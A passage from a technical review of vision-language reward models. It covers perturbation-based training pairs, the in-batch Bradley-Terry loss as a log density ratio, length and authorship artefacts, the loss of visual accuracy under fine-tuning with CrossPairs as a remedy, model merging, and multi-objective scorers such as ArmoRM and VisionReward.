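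Editing text can introduce its own confound, because the changes may be recognisable. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined benchmarks that used simple rules to make false captions, and found that many of these captions were implausible or ungrammatical, such as grapes "inside a plate". It tested two models that never saw the images, one rating plausibility and the other grammar. On nine of ten benchmark tasks, these models picked the true caption more often than the best of 17 CLIP models.

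The perturbations of Li and colleagues may have the same weakness. One of their examples changes a black motorcycle to purple, a less common colour, and a spliced caption can change subject abruptly. In the earlier test with edits that left captions true, the 2B head showed almost no preference for the unedited captions, which is some evidence against this explanation for that head.

### The in-batch loss

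Li and colleagues train on small batches of eight pairs and compare every original in the batch with every negative, meaning every rejected response. They average the Bradley-Terry loss over all these comparisons. With $-\log\sigma(z)$ written out as $\log(1+e^{-z})$, this gives

$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{64}\sum_{i,j=1}^{8}\log\Big(1+e^{-\beta(s_i^{+}-s_j^{-})}\Big), \qquad \beta = 0.1.$$

Here $s_i^{+}$ is the score of the $i$-th original and $s_j^{-}$ is the score of the $j$-th negative, each scored with its own image and prompt. The batch yields 64 comparisons, eight between an original and its own negative and 56 between an original and a negative from a different pair.

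These 56 comparisons change what the scores mean. With ordinary preference pairs, adding a different constant to each prompt's scores doesn't change the loss. Here the loss also compares scores across images, so if the scores are unrestricted, the constant must be the same for every score to leave the loss unchanged. This puts all the scores on one scale, but that scale measures how much more a response resembles an original than a negative, which may differ from how much people would like it.

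### The ideal score is a log density ratio

Suppose for a moment that the scorer could assign any score to any response. Take two combinations of an image, a prompt and a response, $a$ and $b$. Let $P(a)$ be the probability of drawing $a$ as an original and $Q(a)$ the probability of drawing it as a negative. Comparisons with $a$ as the original and $b$ as the negative then occur in proportion to $P(a)Q(b)$, and the reverse in proportion to $P(b)Q(a)$. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the actual proportion:

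$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(s(a)-s(b))\big) = \frac{P(a)Q(b)}{P(a)Q(b)+P(b)Q(a)}.$$

Solving for the difference in scores gives

$$\beta\,(s(a)-s(b)) = \log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)} - \log\frac{P(b)}{Q(b)}.$$

One function satisfies this for every $a$ and $b$:

$$s^{*}(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)} + C,$$

where $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability of response $y$ among the originals for input $x$, and $q(y\mid x)$ is its probability among the negatives. The score is the logarithm of a density ratio. With $\beta=1$ and $C=0$, a response that is four times as common among the originals as among the negatives scores $\log 4$, about 1.4. One that is equally common in both groups scores zero.

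The result covers only the 56 comparisons between different pairs. In the other eight, the negative depends on the original it is compared with, which shifts the optimum. Li and colleagues give an example with two possible responses, where the margin would be $\log 16$ (2.8) with the 56 comparisons alone but is $\log 11$ (2.4) with all 64. The derivation also assumes that anything that can occur as a negative can occur as an original. This assumption fails when the negative is another image's caption, and the ideal score would then have no lower limit.

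The formula contains no measure of how wrong a response is. If a generator makes a kind of mistake that the edits never produce, the training pairs don't ensure that the mistake lowers the score.

### Why an edited caption teaches more than an unrelated one

Li and colleagues use a simplified case to show what the head learns from each kind of negative. In this case, each response has a topic and is either correct or incorrect, and 90% of the original captions on every topic are correct.

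In the first case, the negatives are captions of other images. These also describe their own images correctly 90% of the time, so correctness cancels out of the density ratio and only the topic remains. If horses are the topic of 60% of captions for this picture but only 2% of captions overall, every caption about horses scores $\log(0.6/0.02)=\log 30$, about 3.4. A caption that gives the wrong number of horses scores as high as the correct one. This score is called pointwise mutual information, and it measures how strongly an image and a caption are associated.

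Now let each negative be an edited copy with the same topic and the opposite correctness. The original is the correct version 90% of the time and the incorrect version 10% of the time. With $\Delta$ for the lead of the correct version and $\beta=1$, the average loss is

$$-0.9\log\sigma(\Delta) - 0.1\log\sigma(-\Delta),$$

which is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta)=0.9$, so

$$\Delta=\log\frac{0.9}{0.1}=\log 9\approx 2.2.$$

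The scorer learns to prefer the correct version, even though one original in ten is wrong. The size of the margin depends on how reliable the originals are, not on how much people mind the error. With 99% correct originals, it would be $\log 99$, or 4.6, whether the mistake was trivial or serious. This example is simplified, since in practice changing a colour in an incorrect caption rarely makes it correct.

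Experiments on text and images support the same conclusion. In an early series, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the whole 2B model. When trained with only other images' captions as negatives, the model correctly ranked 99% of pairs like its training pairs but scored 55.9% on Multimodal RewardBench, slightly below the untrained log-likelihood baseline. With same-image perturbations as negatives, it scored 58.2% on the benchmark.

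For generated images, a head trained on the frozen backbone with unrelated images as negatives scored 52.7% on the text-to-image pairs of Multimodal RewardBench 2, where always choosing the more common label scores 53.2%. A head trained with images rendered from edited prompts as negatives scored 56.0%. With 1,000 test pairs, the 3.3-point gap between the two heads is only about one and a half standard errors, so the image result is weaker support than the theory might suggest.

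### What a linear head learns from the pairs

A linear head cannot represent the density ratio in general, because it has only one weight per number in the hidden state. Let $d$ be the pooled state of the original minus that of the negative in a comparison. With a fixed quadratic penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the weights, the best weights satisfy

$$w^{*}=\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\,\mathbb E\big[\sigma(-\beta\,w^{*\top}d)\;d\big].$$

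The direction of the head is an average of the differences $d$, each weighted by the probability that the head still assigns to the wrong order. These weights are the slopes of the Bradley-Terry loss, so pairs that the head ranks in the wrong order count most.

Suppose that colour edits change only the first number of a two-number hidden state and counting edits change only the second, each by 1. If 90% of the pairs are colour edits and the rest are counting edits, then with $\beta=1$ and $\lambda=0.1$ the equation gives weights of about 1.56 for colour and 0.40 for counting. Colour edits are nine times as common but get only about four times the weight, because they count for less as the head learns to rank them correctly. Changing the mix of edits therefore changes the head, even when both kinds are always present.

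By contrast, making the same kind of edit more often in each caption had little effect on benchmark accuracy. Li and colleagues substituted one word, three words or every eligible word (13.6 on average). Accuracy on held-out pairs of the same kind rose from 82.0% to 97.3% and then 99.6%, but accuracy on the trainable categories of Multimodal RewardBench was 57.4%, 56.3% and 57.6%. They argue that such edits re-weight much the same differences, so the resulting heads put the benchmark pairs in nearly the same order.

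### Perturbations against RLAIF-V

Li and colleagues compared constructed pairs with RLAIF-V directly, training heads on the frozen 2B backbone with 15,000 pairs of each kind:

| Training pairs | Held-out pairs of the same kind | Trainable categories | VL-RewardBench | Its hallucination pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word substitutions only | 82.0% | 57.4% | 70.9% | 78.1% |
| Mixed edits | 92% | 58.4% | 67.9% | 76.9% |
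| RLAIF-V | 55.1% | 54.4% | 66.0% | 73.7% |

The perturbations did better on every measure, including hallucination, which RLAIF-V was designed to reduce. RLAIF-V may have had an advantage, because its data overlaps with 326 of the 1,247 pairs in VL-RewardBench. On the remaining 921 pairs, word substitutions scored 74.7% and RLAIF-V 67.2%.

Each result comes from a single seed, and some of the gaps are small. On VL-RewardBench overall, the mixed edits lead by about one standard error, assuming the two results are independent. The comparison also matched the number of pairs but not the amount of text. The captions averaged 204 tokens and the RLAIF-V answers 86, so the perturbation heads saw 6.1 to 6.4 million response tokens, while the RLAIF-V head saw 2.6 million. This difference may matter less than it seems, because mean pooling turns each response into one vector whatever its length, but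 longer responses could still give more informative averages.

The head ranked only 55.1% of held-out RLAIF-V pairs correctly, so it had barely learned to separate preferred from rejected answers even on the kind of data it was trained on. The pairs do contain useful information, since fine-tuning the whole backbone on them gave 61.3% on the trainable categories. The test therefore shows only that perturbations are easier for a linear head on a frozen backbone to learn from. They may not be better preference data for other scorers.

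### Two heads with similar scores

If the mix of differences in the training pairs sets a head's direction, two heads trained on different mixes can agree on one benchmark and disagree on another. To test this, Li and colleagues ranked their perturbations by how much each one lowered the CLIP score between image and caption. They then trained one 2B head on the quarter with the largest drops and another on the quarter with the smallest, using 15,000 pairs for each.

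On the trainable categories, the heads scored 59.7% and 60.3%. On the hallucination pairs of VL-RewardBench, they scored 72.0% and 78.4%. With 749 pairs, this 6.4-point gap is nearly three standard errors, again treating the results as independent. The order reversed on the benchmark's reasoning pairs, at 63.4% and 56.8%, but that gap is less certain because there are only 317 pairs. A repeat on the 4B backbone with 5,000 pairs per head gave a smaller hallucination gap of 4.4 points, in favour of the head trained on edits that CLIP could detect.

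The two sets of edits probably differ in more than how visible the change is to CLIP. CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens of a caption, and these captions average 150 words. In 43% of the analysed pairs, the edit came after this limit, so the measured drop was exactly zero. The set with the smallest drops came from pairs like these, so many of its edits were late in the caption, where a change affects fewer of the hidden states that the head averages. The experiment still shows that heads with similar accuracy on one benchmark can differ, but it does not establish that CLIP's ability to detect the edits caused the difference.

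### The length artefact

The clearest case of a head learning something unintended is the safety category of Multimodal RewardBench. The 2B head scored 99.8% there and the 8B head 18.7%, though both were trained on the same kind of caption edits, which teach nothing about safety. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the opposite correlations with length described earlier, where the 2B head gives shorter responses higher scores and the 8B head gives longer ones higher scores. Chance variation between seeds does not explain the gap, since over eight seeds of their brief layer-by-layer training, the 2B heads averaged 96.7% and the 8B heads 56.9%.

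The artefact is large enough to reverse a ranking. The 2B head scored 70.8% over the whole benchmark and the 8B head scored 65.9%. But on the five trainable categories, which exclude safety, the 8B head scored 65.8% and the 2B head 60.2%.

Word substitutions don't prevent the head from learning a length preference, because comparing a caption with a copy of equal length neither rewards nor penalises length. The weight on length then comes from the other comparisons in the batch, which involve captions of different images and different lengths. The splices and shuffles also make the negatives about 5% shorter than the originals overall. Taken alone, that should make the head favour longer responses, yet the 2B head favours shorter ones, so how the backbone represents text must matter too.

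Matching the average length of originals and negatives would not solve the problem either. Suppose there are two kinds of content and two lengths:

| | Short, original | Long, original | Short, negative | Long, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content A | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Content B | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% |

Half of the originals and half of the negatives are long. But for content A, the density ratio is 4 for short responses and 1/4 for long ones, so length still changes the score. Length stops affecting the ideal score only when the originals and negatives have the same distribution of lengths for each kind of content.

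### Captions that teach authorship

A head can learn to detect who wrote a response instead of which response is better. Li and colleagues trained a 2B head to prefer the PixMo caption of an image over a caption that a VLM had written for the same image. The head scored 36.0% on Multimodal RewardBench. Random errors would have left it near 50%, so it had learned something systematic that worked against the benchmark's labels. The researchers conclude that it had learned to tell human writing from model writing, which doesn't help when models wrote both responses.

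Another head, trained to prefer the model's own captions over edited copies of them, reached 68.9% accuracy, about the same as with edited PixMo captions. The two responses in each pair now matched in author and style. Model-written text is therefore usable as training data for a head, provided both responses come from the same author. Pairs of correct and incorrect outputs from a single generator also meet this condition.

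## Keeping the backbone frozen, adapting it or retraining it

Training the backbone along with the head lets the hidden states change to fit the preference pairs. Li and colleagues measured the benefit on RLAIF-V pairs, from which their heads on frozen backbones had learned little. With 15,000 of these pairs, a head on the frozen 2B backbone scored 57.7% on Multimodal RewardBench. Fine-tuning everything except the vision encoder raised the score to 68.6%. Training the head alone for longer would probably not have closed the gap, because it was already trained on twice as many pairs as the fine-tuned model, counting repeats. The gain was smaller on the five trainable categories (6.9 points) and on the VL-RewardBench pairs that don't overlap with RLAIF-V (5.5 points).

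If the frozen hidden states have no direction that a linear head can use to predict preference, fine-tuning can create one. It can also disrupt what the backbone learned earlier, including its ability to recognize details in an image.

### The erosion of visual reasoning

HPSv3 is a scorer of generated images that its developers fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 1.3 million preference pairs. Su and colleagues compared it with the original model, using the probability of "Yes" as the original model's score:

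| Test | What it requires | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageRewardDB | Predicting human preference | 56.6% | 66.8% |
| Winoground | Telling apart two arrangements of the same things | 83.4% | 66.9% |
| SugarCrepe, swaps | Matching attributes to objects | 95.7% | 72.1% |
| WhatsUp | Recognising positions | 97.0% | 85.9% |
| CV-Bench, counting | Counting objects | 70.5% | 62.7% |
| CountBench | Counting up to ten | 85.9% | 87.2% |

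HPSv3 gained about 10 points at predicting preferences but lost more than that on three of the five visual tests. It also did worse than the much smaller ImageReward at spotting an object added to a caption (79.9% against 96.1%). More preference data evidently did not protect the backbone's visual abilities.

### What the inverted test measures

Every test in the table except ImageRewardDB reverses the usual comparison by giving the scorer one image, for which it must score the correct prompt higher than an incorrect one. Su and colleagues do this so that differences between images in style and defects cannot determine the result.

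To see why inverting the test helps, write $s(c,I)$ for the score of image $I$ under prompt $c$, and split it into two parts:

$$s(c,I) = a(I) + m(c,I).$$

Here $a(I)$ is the image's average score over all prompts, which captures its general attractiveness, and $m(c,I)$ is what depends on the match with the prompt. When two prompts share an image, $a(I)$ cancels:

$$s(c^{+},I) - s(c^{-},I) = m(c^{+},I) - m(c^{-},I).$$

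However, the inverted test brings in a different problem. Ordinary preference pairs leave each prompt's scores free to shift by a constant, and the inverted test compares scores across prompts. Consider these invented scores for two images:

| | "a black mug with red liquid" | "a red mug with black liquid" |
|---|---|---|
| Picture of the black mug | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Picture of the red mug | 1.0 | 4.5 |

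The scorer picks the right picture for each prompt, but for the picture of the black mug it prefers the wrong prompt, by 3.5 to 3.0. Subtracting 1 from every score in the second column would fix this mistake without changing which picture wins for either prompt. A scorer can therefore fail the inverted test and still rank the images for each prompt correctly. This problem probably affects the original model's "Yes" probability less, since that model was trained to answer questions. HPSv3's losses may therefore overstate how much worse it has become at its usual task.

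The two models also produce scores differently, so a lower result for HPSv3 could mean that its backbone lost visual information or that its new head doesn't use information that is still there. The remedies that Su and colleagues tried give some evidence on this.

### Four attempts to limit the damage

In these experiments, Su and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on ImageRewardDB for three epochs. Their "full fine-tuning" updates all the weights in the last nine layers of the language model, about a third of its parameters. The damage occurred even though the vision encoder and projector stayed frozen, so freezing the encoder is not enough to prevent it.

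The first remedy was to train LoRA adapters on the same nine layers. With rank-8 adapters, the scorer kept slightly more of its visual accuracy but lost some accuracy on preferences. Both effects were slightly larger with rank-2 adapters, and also with the second remedy, fine-tuning only the last four layers. None of these scorers came close to the original model on the visual tests.

The third remedy, weight merging, averages the original and fine-tuned weights:

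$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{tuned}}.$$

A λ of 0 gives the original backbone and a λ of 1 the fine-tuned one, and the head always came from the fine-tuned scorer. Preference accuracy was highest with the unmerged fine-tuned backbone (λ = 1). Visual accuracy fell below a straight line between the two endpoints and was especially poor when λ was small, probably because the head had been trained on the fine-tuned hidden states and did not suit the original ones.

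For the fourth remedy, Su and colleagues dropped the head and trained the probability of "Yes" directly on preference pairs. Visual accuracy began near the original model's level and declined only mildly. Preference accuracy was about 2 points lower than with a head.

Part of that disadvantage may come from the loss function, which puts the difference between two "Yes" probabilities into the Bradley-Terry formula. Two probabilities can differ by at most 1, so the predicted preference cannot exceed $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, even when one probability is 1 and the other is 0. Using log-odds instead of probabilities would remove this limit.

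These results suggest that much of the damage lies in the readout, because training the same nine layers with the original readout did far less harm. The scorers with new heads also did worse on the visual tests early in training than later. This would be expected if a randomly initialised head read the hidden states poorly at first. If training were gradually overwriting visual knowledge, the early checkpoints should have kept the most of it. A head trained on a fully frozen backbone would help separate the two explanations, but Su and colleagues report no score for one.

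### CrossPairs

The remedy that worked best was a change in the training data. CrossPairs are preference pairs with one image and two prompts, one correct and one incorrect, so they have the same form as the inverted test. Their loss depends only on $m(c,I)$, and general attractiveness cannot help the scorer fit them. Su and colleagues made them from existing datasets without collecting new annotations:

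| Source | How the incorrect prompt differs | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | Attributes swapped between geometric objects | 8,750 |
| SpatialSense and VSR | Spatial relation reversed, such as left for right | 16,376 |
| TallyQA | Count changed by one | 10,318 |
| ColorSwap | Colours exchanged between objects | 2,000 |

They mixed these 37,444 pairs with 119,765 ordinary pairs from ImageRewardDB, so the two sides shared an image in about 24% of the mixture. They used the same head and Bradley-Terry loss for both kinds of pair, and again trained only the head and the last nine layers of the language model. The ordinary pairs train the scorer to predict which images people like, while the CrossPairs make its score depend on what a picture shows.

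| Training of the 2B model | ImageRewardDB | All eight visual tests | Six tests without counting | Two counting tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, "Yes" readout | 55.3% | 85.4% | 90.0% | 71.6% |
| Ordinary pairs only | 66.3% | 78.4% | 80.9% | 71.0% |
| Ordinary pairs and CrossPairs | 66.3% | 85.3% | 86.8% | 81.0% |

CrossPairs brought the visual average back to the original model's level without lowering preference accuracy, but the recovery was uneven. Counting improved well beyond the original model, which made up for losses elsewhere. Accuracy on the spatial relations in CV-Bench fell from 87.3% in the original model to 78.9% with ordinary pairs and 74.5% with CrossPairs. On Winoground, CrossPairs recovered only about half of the loss, raising the score from 66.8% to 71.6%, compared with 75.9% for the original model.

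The CrossPairs closely resemble the visual tests, so the gains could reflect practice with the format, including better-calibrated scores across prompts. Results on MJ-Bench make this less likely to be the whole explanation. Its alignment pairs have the usual form of two generated images for one prompt, and CrossPairs raised accuracy on them from 62.4% to 68.0%. Accuracy also rose from 61.5% to 68.4% on pairs about actions, which none of the edited prompts target.

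Su and colleagues also used the same visual datasets as ordinary question-answering data. They trained the scorer on preference pairs through its head, and on the visual questions through the usual next-token loss on its written answers. This version reached 65.2% on ImageRewardDB and averaged 82.2% on the visual tests, below CrossPairs on both. This fits the idea that visual knowledge must reach the head to be useful. Answering questions trains the backbone and its word output, but only CrossPairs require the head to use the backbone's visual information.

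On a second backbone, SmolVLM2-2.2B, ordinary pairs lowered the visual average from 76.1% to 69.4%, and adding CrossPairs raised it only to 73.6%. The drop is therefore not limited to Qwen3-VL, and CrossPairs may not always fully reverse it.

Zhou and colleagues had earlier used a similar idea in LLaVA-Reward, adding 70,000 pairs that matched a prompt's best images with a very similar prompt, or the prompt with a very similar image. Leaving these pairs out lowered accuracy on MJ-Bench's alignment pairs from 66.1% to 64.5%. The effect was smaller than that of CrossPairs, perhaps because a similar prompt found in a dataset may still describe the image fairly well, while an edited prompt usually contradicts it.

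### Adapters against full fine-tuning

Su and colleagues lost some preference accuracy with LoRA, but Zhou and colleagues found that it did better than full fine-tuning at scoring fidelity. Their Phi-3.5-vision scorer reached 91.1% on MJ-Bench with LoRA and 86.3% with full fine-tuning, counting ties. Full fine-tuning also took more than twice as long. The vision encoder stayed frozen in both versions here too.

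The two results are compatible because the tests differed. Both groups trained on ImageReward's data, but Su and colleagues measured preference accuracy on held-out pairs from the same collection, while Zhou and colleagues used a separate benchmark. Full fine-tuning gives the scorer more freedom to fit patterns specific to one dataset, which helps on new data from that dataset and can hurt on others. This explanation is untested, and the experiments also differ in backbone, objective and number of trained layers. Zhou and colleagues compared the two methods on fidelity only, so their result only weakly supports a general rule in favour of LoRA.

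The choice of backbone mattered about as much. Using LoRA on Qwen2.5-VL instead of Phi-3.5-vision raised accuracy on the same fidelity pairs to 94.3%. A 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT backbone scored 90.8%, so size alone does not explain the improvement.

### Skywork-VL Reward

In *Skywork-VL Reward*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) retrained most of the backbone on a broad mixture of data. Like HPSv3, their model is built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but it scores text responses. They froze the vision encoder to protect its abilities and trained the projector, the language model and a head that reads the final hidden state after the last token of the answer.

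The final dataset has about 190,000 pairs, roughly 70% of them with images. It combines public preference data, including RLAIF-V and judgments by GPT-4o, with human judgments of scientific and mathematical reasoning. Training had two stages:

1. The first used only multimodal pairs, for two epochs at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$.
2. The second added text-only pairs, for two more epochs at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$.

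The first stage teaches the model to judge answers about images. The second extends this to text, using smaller steps that should limit how much the new pairs undo what the model learned in the first. The finished scorer reached 90.1% on RewardBench, a text benchmark, compared with 82.1% for the original model. Specialised text reward models reached up to 93.1%.

The trained scorer reached 73.1% overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench, compared with 48.0% for the original model prompted as a judge and 65.8% for GPT-4o. Relative to the original model, accuracy nearly doubled on hallucination pairs, from 42.0% to 80.0%, and rose from 43.4% to 66.0% on general questions. Accuracy on reasoning fell from 63.0% to 61.0%, which is too small a change to be evidence of a real decline.

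Some of the gain may not come from better judgment, because the training data include RLAIF-V, which overlaps with VL-RewardBench. Models that Li and colleagues fine-tuned on RLAIF-V scored about 80% on the overlapping pairs, compared with 60 to 64% for models not trained on it. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o replace preferred answers that received a low score from a preliminary reward model or barely beat the rejected answer. The replacements make the pairs clearer, but they also let the scorer do better in training by recognising GPT-4o's writing.

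### Merging in a text reward model

Merging existing models is another way to change the backbone, and it requires no training on new pairs. In *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) merged Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, a VLM, with Tulu-2.5-RM, a reward model for text. Both are built on Llama-3.1-8B, so their transformer layers correspond weight for weight. The merged scorer takes its vision encoder and adapter from the VLM and its head from the reward model, and the layers in between combine weights from both.

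The simplest method averages the corresponding weights. Another, called task arithmetic, works with how far each model has moved from their common ancestor:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \lambda(\theta_{\text{VLM}}-\theta_{\text{pre}}) + \lambda(\theta_{\text{RM}}-\theta_{\text{pre}}).$$

Suppose a weight was 1.0 in the ancestor, 1.3 in the VLM and 0.8 in the reward model. Equal averaging gives 1.05, which halves both changes. Task arithmetic with $\lambda=1$ adds both changes in full and gives $1.0+0.3-0.2=1.1$. A third method, DARE, keeps only a fraction of each model's changes and rescales them before adding.

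| Scorer | VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision as a judge | 42.9% |
| Tulu-2.5-RM, text only | 38.9% |
| Tulu-2.5-RM with the VLM's description of the image | 43.8% |
| Equal or weighted averaging | 51.0% |
| Task arithmetic | 57.9% |
| DARE with task arithmetic | 59.7% |
| The same without the image | 44.5% |

On this benchmark, the best merged model beat both of its components by a wide margin, but both components scored below chance. The merged model's accuracy dropped by 15 points without the image, so it does use what the vision encoder provides. On MMMU-Pro, a set of hard questions about images, however, the same model was slightly better at choosing among eight answers without the image (32.1%) than with it (30.3%).

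The method needs no gradient updates, but it still depends on preference labels. The text reward model was trained on preferences, and Li, Lin and colleagues used 400 RLAIF-V examples to choose settings such as $\lambda$. They tested only Llama models, and the method requires a suitable text reward model derived from the same base model as the VLM.

Merging failed for Su and colleagues because their goal was harder than that of Li, Lin and colleagues. They wanted to restore a VLM's visual accuracy, which was already high, without losing the preferences it had just learned, whereas Li, Lin and colleagues wanted to add preferences to a model that was a poor judge.

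### When freezing is enough

A frozen backbone works well when its hidden states already separate good responses from bad ones and the training pairs isolate that difference. This seems to be true for detecting false descriptions. Li and colleagues trained a head on a frozen 2B backbone using edited captions. It scored 68.2% on Multimodal RewardBench, almost the same as the 68.6% from fine-tuning on RLAIF-V. Their head on a frozen 8B backbone scored 76.5% on VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs, not far below Skywork-VL Reward's 80.0%, and 63.1% on reasoning, slightly above Skywork-VL Reward's 61.0%.

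On general questions, the frozen 8B head scored 42.5%, compared with 66.0% for Skywork-VL Reward. The two scorers were also trained on different data, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of freezing alone. It is consistent with the RLAIF-V result, where the frozen head did poorly on pairs that differed in many ways at once. For open-ended preferences, training at least part of the backbone is probably worthwhile, provided the data include pairs that test visual reading and someone checks this ability afterwards.

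There may be less reason to retrain larger backbones. In Li and colleagues' comparison across backbone sizes, full fine-tuning matched the frozen head on Multimodal RewardBench only at 8B and above. At 32B, full fine-tuning trailed the frozen head on VL-RewardBench, although they had stopped that run early.

Freezing the backbone keeps its features intact during training, but doesn't guarantee that the head will use them. On Multimodal RewardBench 2, for example, Li and colleagues' frozen 32B model averaged 59.9% over the four tasks with a head trained on captions, but 64.6% when prompted as a judge with the same weights. The backbone could therefore make distinctions that the head had not learned to use.

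## Scoring several objectives at once

A single preference score can hide a disagreement between qualities. Take two generated images for the same prompt, with invented scores on three objectives:

| | Alignment | Fidelity | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Image B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Image A matches the prompt better, and image B has fewer visual defects. One overall number per image would not show this. A multi-objective scorer keeps the separate scores and combines them at the end, usually as a weighted sum:

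$$R(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k(x)\,s_k(x,y).$$

Here $s_k$ is the score on objective $k$ and $\alpha_k$ is its weight, which may depend on the input $x$. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the totals are

$$R_A = 0.54+0.10+0.16=0.80, \qquad R_B = 0.36+0.18+0.16=0.70,$$

so A wins. With weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, B wins by 0.82 to 0.64. In general, A wins when the weight on alignment is more than a third larger than the weight on fidelity. Safety cannot affect the order here because both images have the same safety score.

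The effect of a weight depends on the scale of the score it multiplies. Multiplying every fidelity score by ten and dividing the fidelity weight by ten leaves the total unchanged. This matters when each objective has its own Bradley-Terry head, because training sets the scale of each head separately.

Splitting the score also adds less than it might seem to. If every objective has a linear head, $s_k = w_k^{\top}\bar h$, and the weights are the same for all inputs, then

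$$R=\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k w_k\Big)^{\top}\bar h,$$

which is just another linear head. Any gain in accuracy has to come from somewhere else, such as more detailed labels, weights that change with the input, or a nonlinear step.

### ArmoRM: ratings and a gate

The main precedent is a text model, ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. It scores chatbot replies on 19 objectives, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and learns these scores from absolute ratings, such as 4 out of 5 for truthfulness. Converting ratings to preference pairs loses information, since a pair rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3.

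A linear layer, trained with squared-error loss, predicts all 19 ratings from the last-layer hidden state of the reply's last token. Because the targets are ratings, each score has a definite zero and scale, unlike Bradley-Terry scores.

The weights come from a gate, a small network that takes the hidden state at the end of the prompt and outputs 19 non-negative numbers that add up to one. The gate can put most of the weight on safety for a prompt that invites a dangerous answer, and on correctness for a mathematics problem. Wang and colleagues trained the gate with the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs from ten datasets.

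ArmoRM's backbone, an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3, stayed frozen in both training stages, and the linear layer stayed frozen while the gate trained. However, the backbone's weights came from a Bradley-Terry reward model, so training on preferences had already shaped its hidden states. ArmoRM is therefore poor evidence of what an ordinary pretrained model's hidden states contain.

Most of the 19 scores rose with verbosity, so any non-negative weighting would have rewarded length. Wang and colleagues corrected each score before weighting it:

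$$s_k' = s_k - \lambda_k\, s_{\text{verbosity}},$$

with $\lambda_k$ chosen so that the corrected score had no rank correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. Suppose $\lambda_k$ is 0.5 for helpfulness. A long reply with 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.6 for verbosity drops to 0.5, while a short reply with 0.7 and 0.2 drops to 0.6 and moves ahead. The correction removes the average relationship, including any part that exists because longer replies really are more helpful. It can also leave a length preference within particular kinds of prompt, for the same reason that matching average lengths in the training pairs does.

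On RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 89.0 and the Bradley-Terry model that supplied its backbone scored 83.6. Accuracy rose from 86.4% to 97.3% on reasoning and from 65.1% to 76.8% on hard chat prompts, but fell from 99.4% to 96.9% on ordinary chat. The two scorers differ in objectives, gate and training data, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the gain.

### VisionReward: yes-or-no answers

*VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) broke preference for generated images into about 60 yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the image clear?" and "Do the human hands avoid obvious errors?" Trained annotators labelled 48,000 images, producing 3 million answers. *VisionReward* fine-tuned CogVLM2, a VLM, to answer the questions, so the backbone is not frozen. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 53–75%, depending on the dimension, to 79–84%. *VisionReward* used VQAScore instead to judge whether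 the image shows what the prompt asks for.

The score adds up the weights of the questions answered "yes":

$$R=\sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad x_i = 1 \text{ for yes and } 0 \text{ for no}.$$

Xu and colleagues learned the weights from 44,000 image pairs with human preferences by fitting a logistic regression to the differences between the two images' answers. This is the Bradley-Terry model with a linear head whose input is a list of answers instead of a hidden state.

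Fitting so few weights takes little preference data. On test pairs from HPSv2's dataset, accuracy was 77.6% with 200 training pairs, 80.3% with 500 and 81.3% with 4,000, and doubling the 4,000 pairs did not change it. Accuracy also rose with the number of questions. Most of the labelling effort in this design therefore goes into the answers to those questions, and someone with different preferences could refit the weights with little new data.

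The finished scorer reached 81.7% on those test pairs, compared with 69.7% for VQAScore alone and 83.3% for HPSv2. Its lead over VQAScore was much smaller on MonetBench, a new test that Xu and colleagues built, at 59.5% to 56.5% excluding ties. MonetBench has at most 500 image pairs, too few to be confident about a three-point gap.

### LLaVA-Reward: one adapter per objective

Zhou and colleagues gave each objective of LLaVA-Reward its own LoRA adapter. To score a different objective, one swaps the adapter and keeps the rest of the language model. The input contains only the image and its prompt, with no instruction that names the objective, so the training data alone define what each adapter scores:

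| Adapter | Labels | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Pairs derived from ImageReward's alignment ratings | 158,000 |
| Fidelity | Pairs derived from ImageReward's fidelity ratings | 84,000 |
| Safety | Images marked safe or unsafe | 8,100 |
| Overall preference | Pairs derived from ImageReward's rankings | 136,000 |

The safety labels describe single images, so the safety adapter uses a classification loss, which is $-\log\sigma(s)$ for a safe image and $-\log(1-\sigma(s))$ for an unsafe one. A score of zero then corresponds to a predicted 50% probability that the image is safe. This justifies applying a threshold to the score, which paired data alone would not.

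Such labels don't distinguish between two images on the same side of the line. For example, two "unsafe" labels don't show which image is worse. This probably explains why accuracy on MJ-Bench's safety pairs was 92.1% without ties but 55.2% with them. If the second figure counts ties as errors, about 40% of the pairs ended in a tie. On alignment, the two figures were almost equal, at 66.2% and 66.1%.

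This design learns no weights for combining the objectives. For an overall score, Zhou and colleagues trained the fourth adapter on overall rankings, so a single number again combines the trade-offs between qualities. To combine the other three scores, a user must put them on comparable scales and choose weights. Each objective also needs its own pass through the language model because each adapter changes the hidden states, whereas several heads on one frozen backbone can share a single pass.

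With separate adapters, adding an objective cannot worsen scoring on the existing ones. However, the adapters cannot learn from each other's data, and Zhou and colleagues list joint training as future work.

### VL-MDR: objectives chosen for each input

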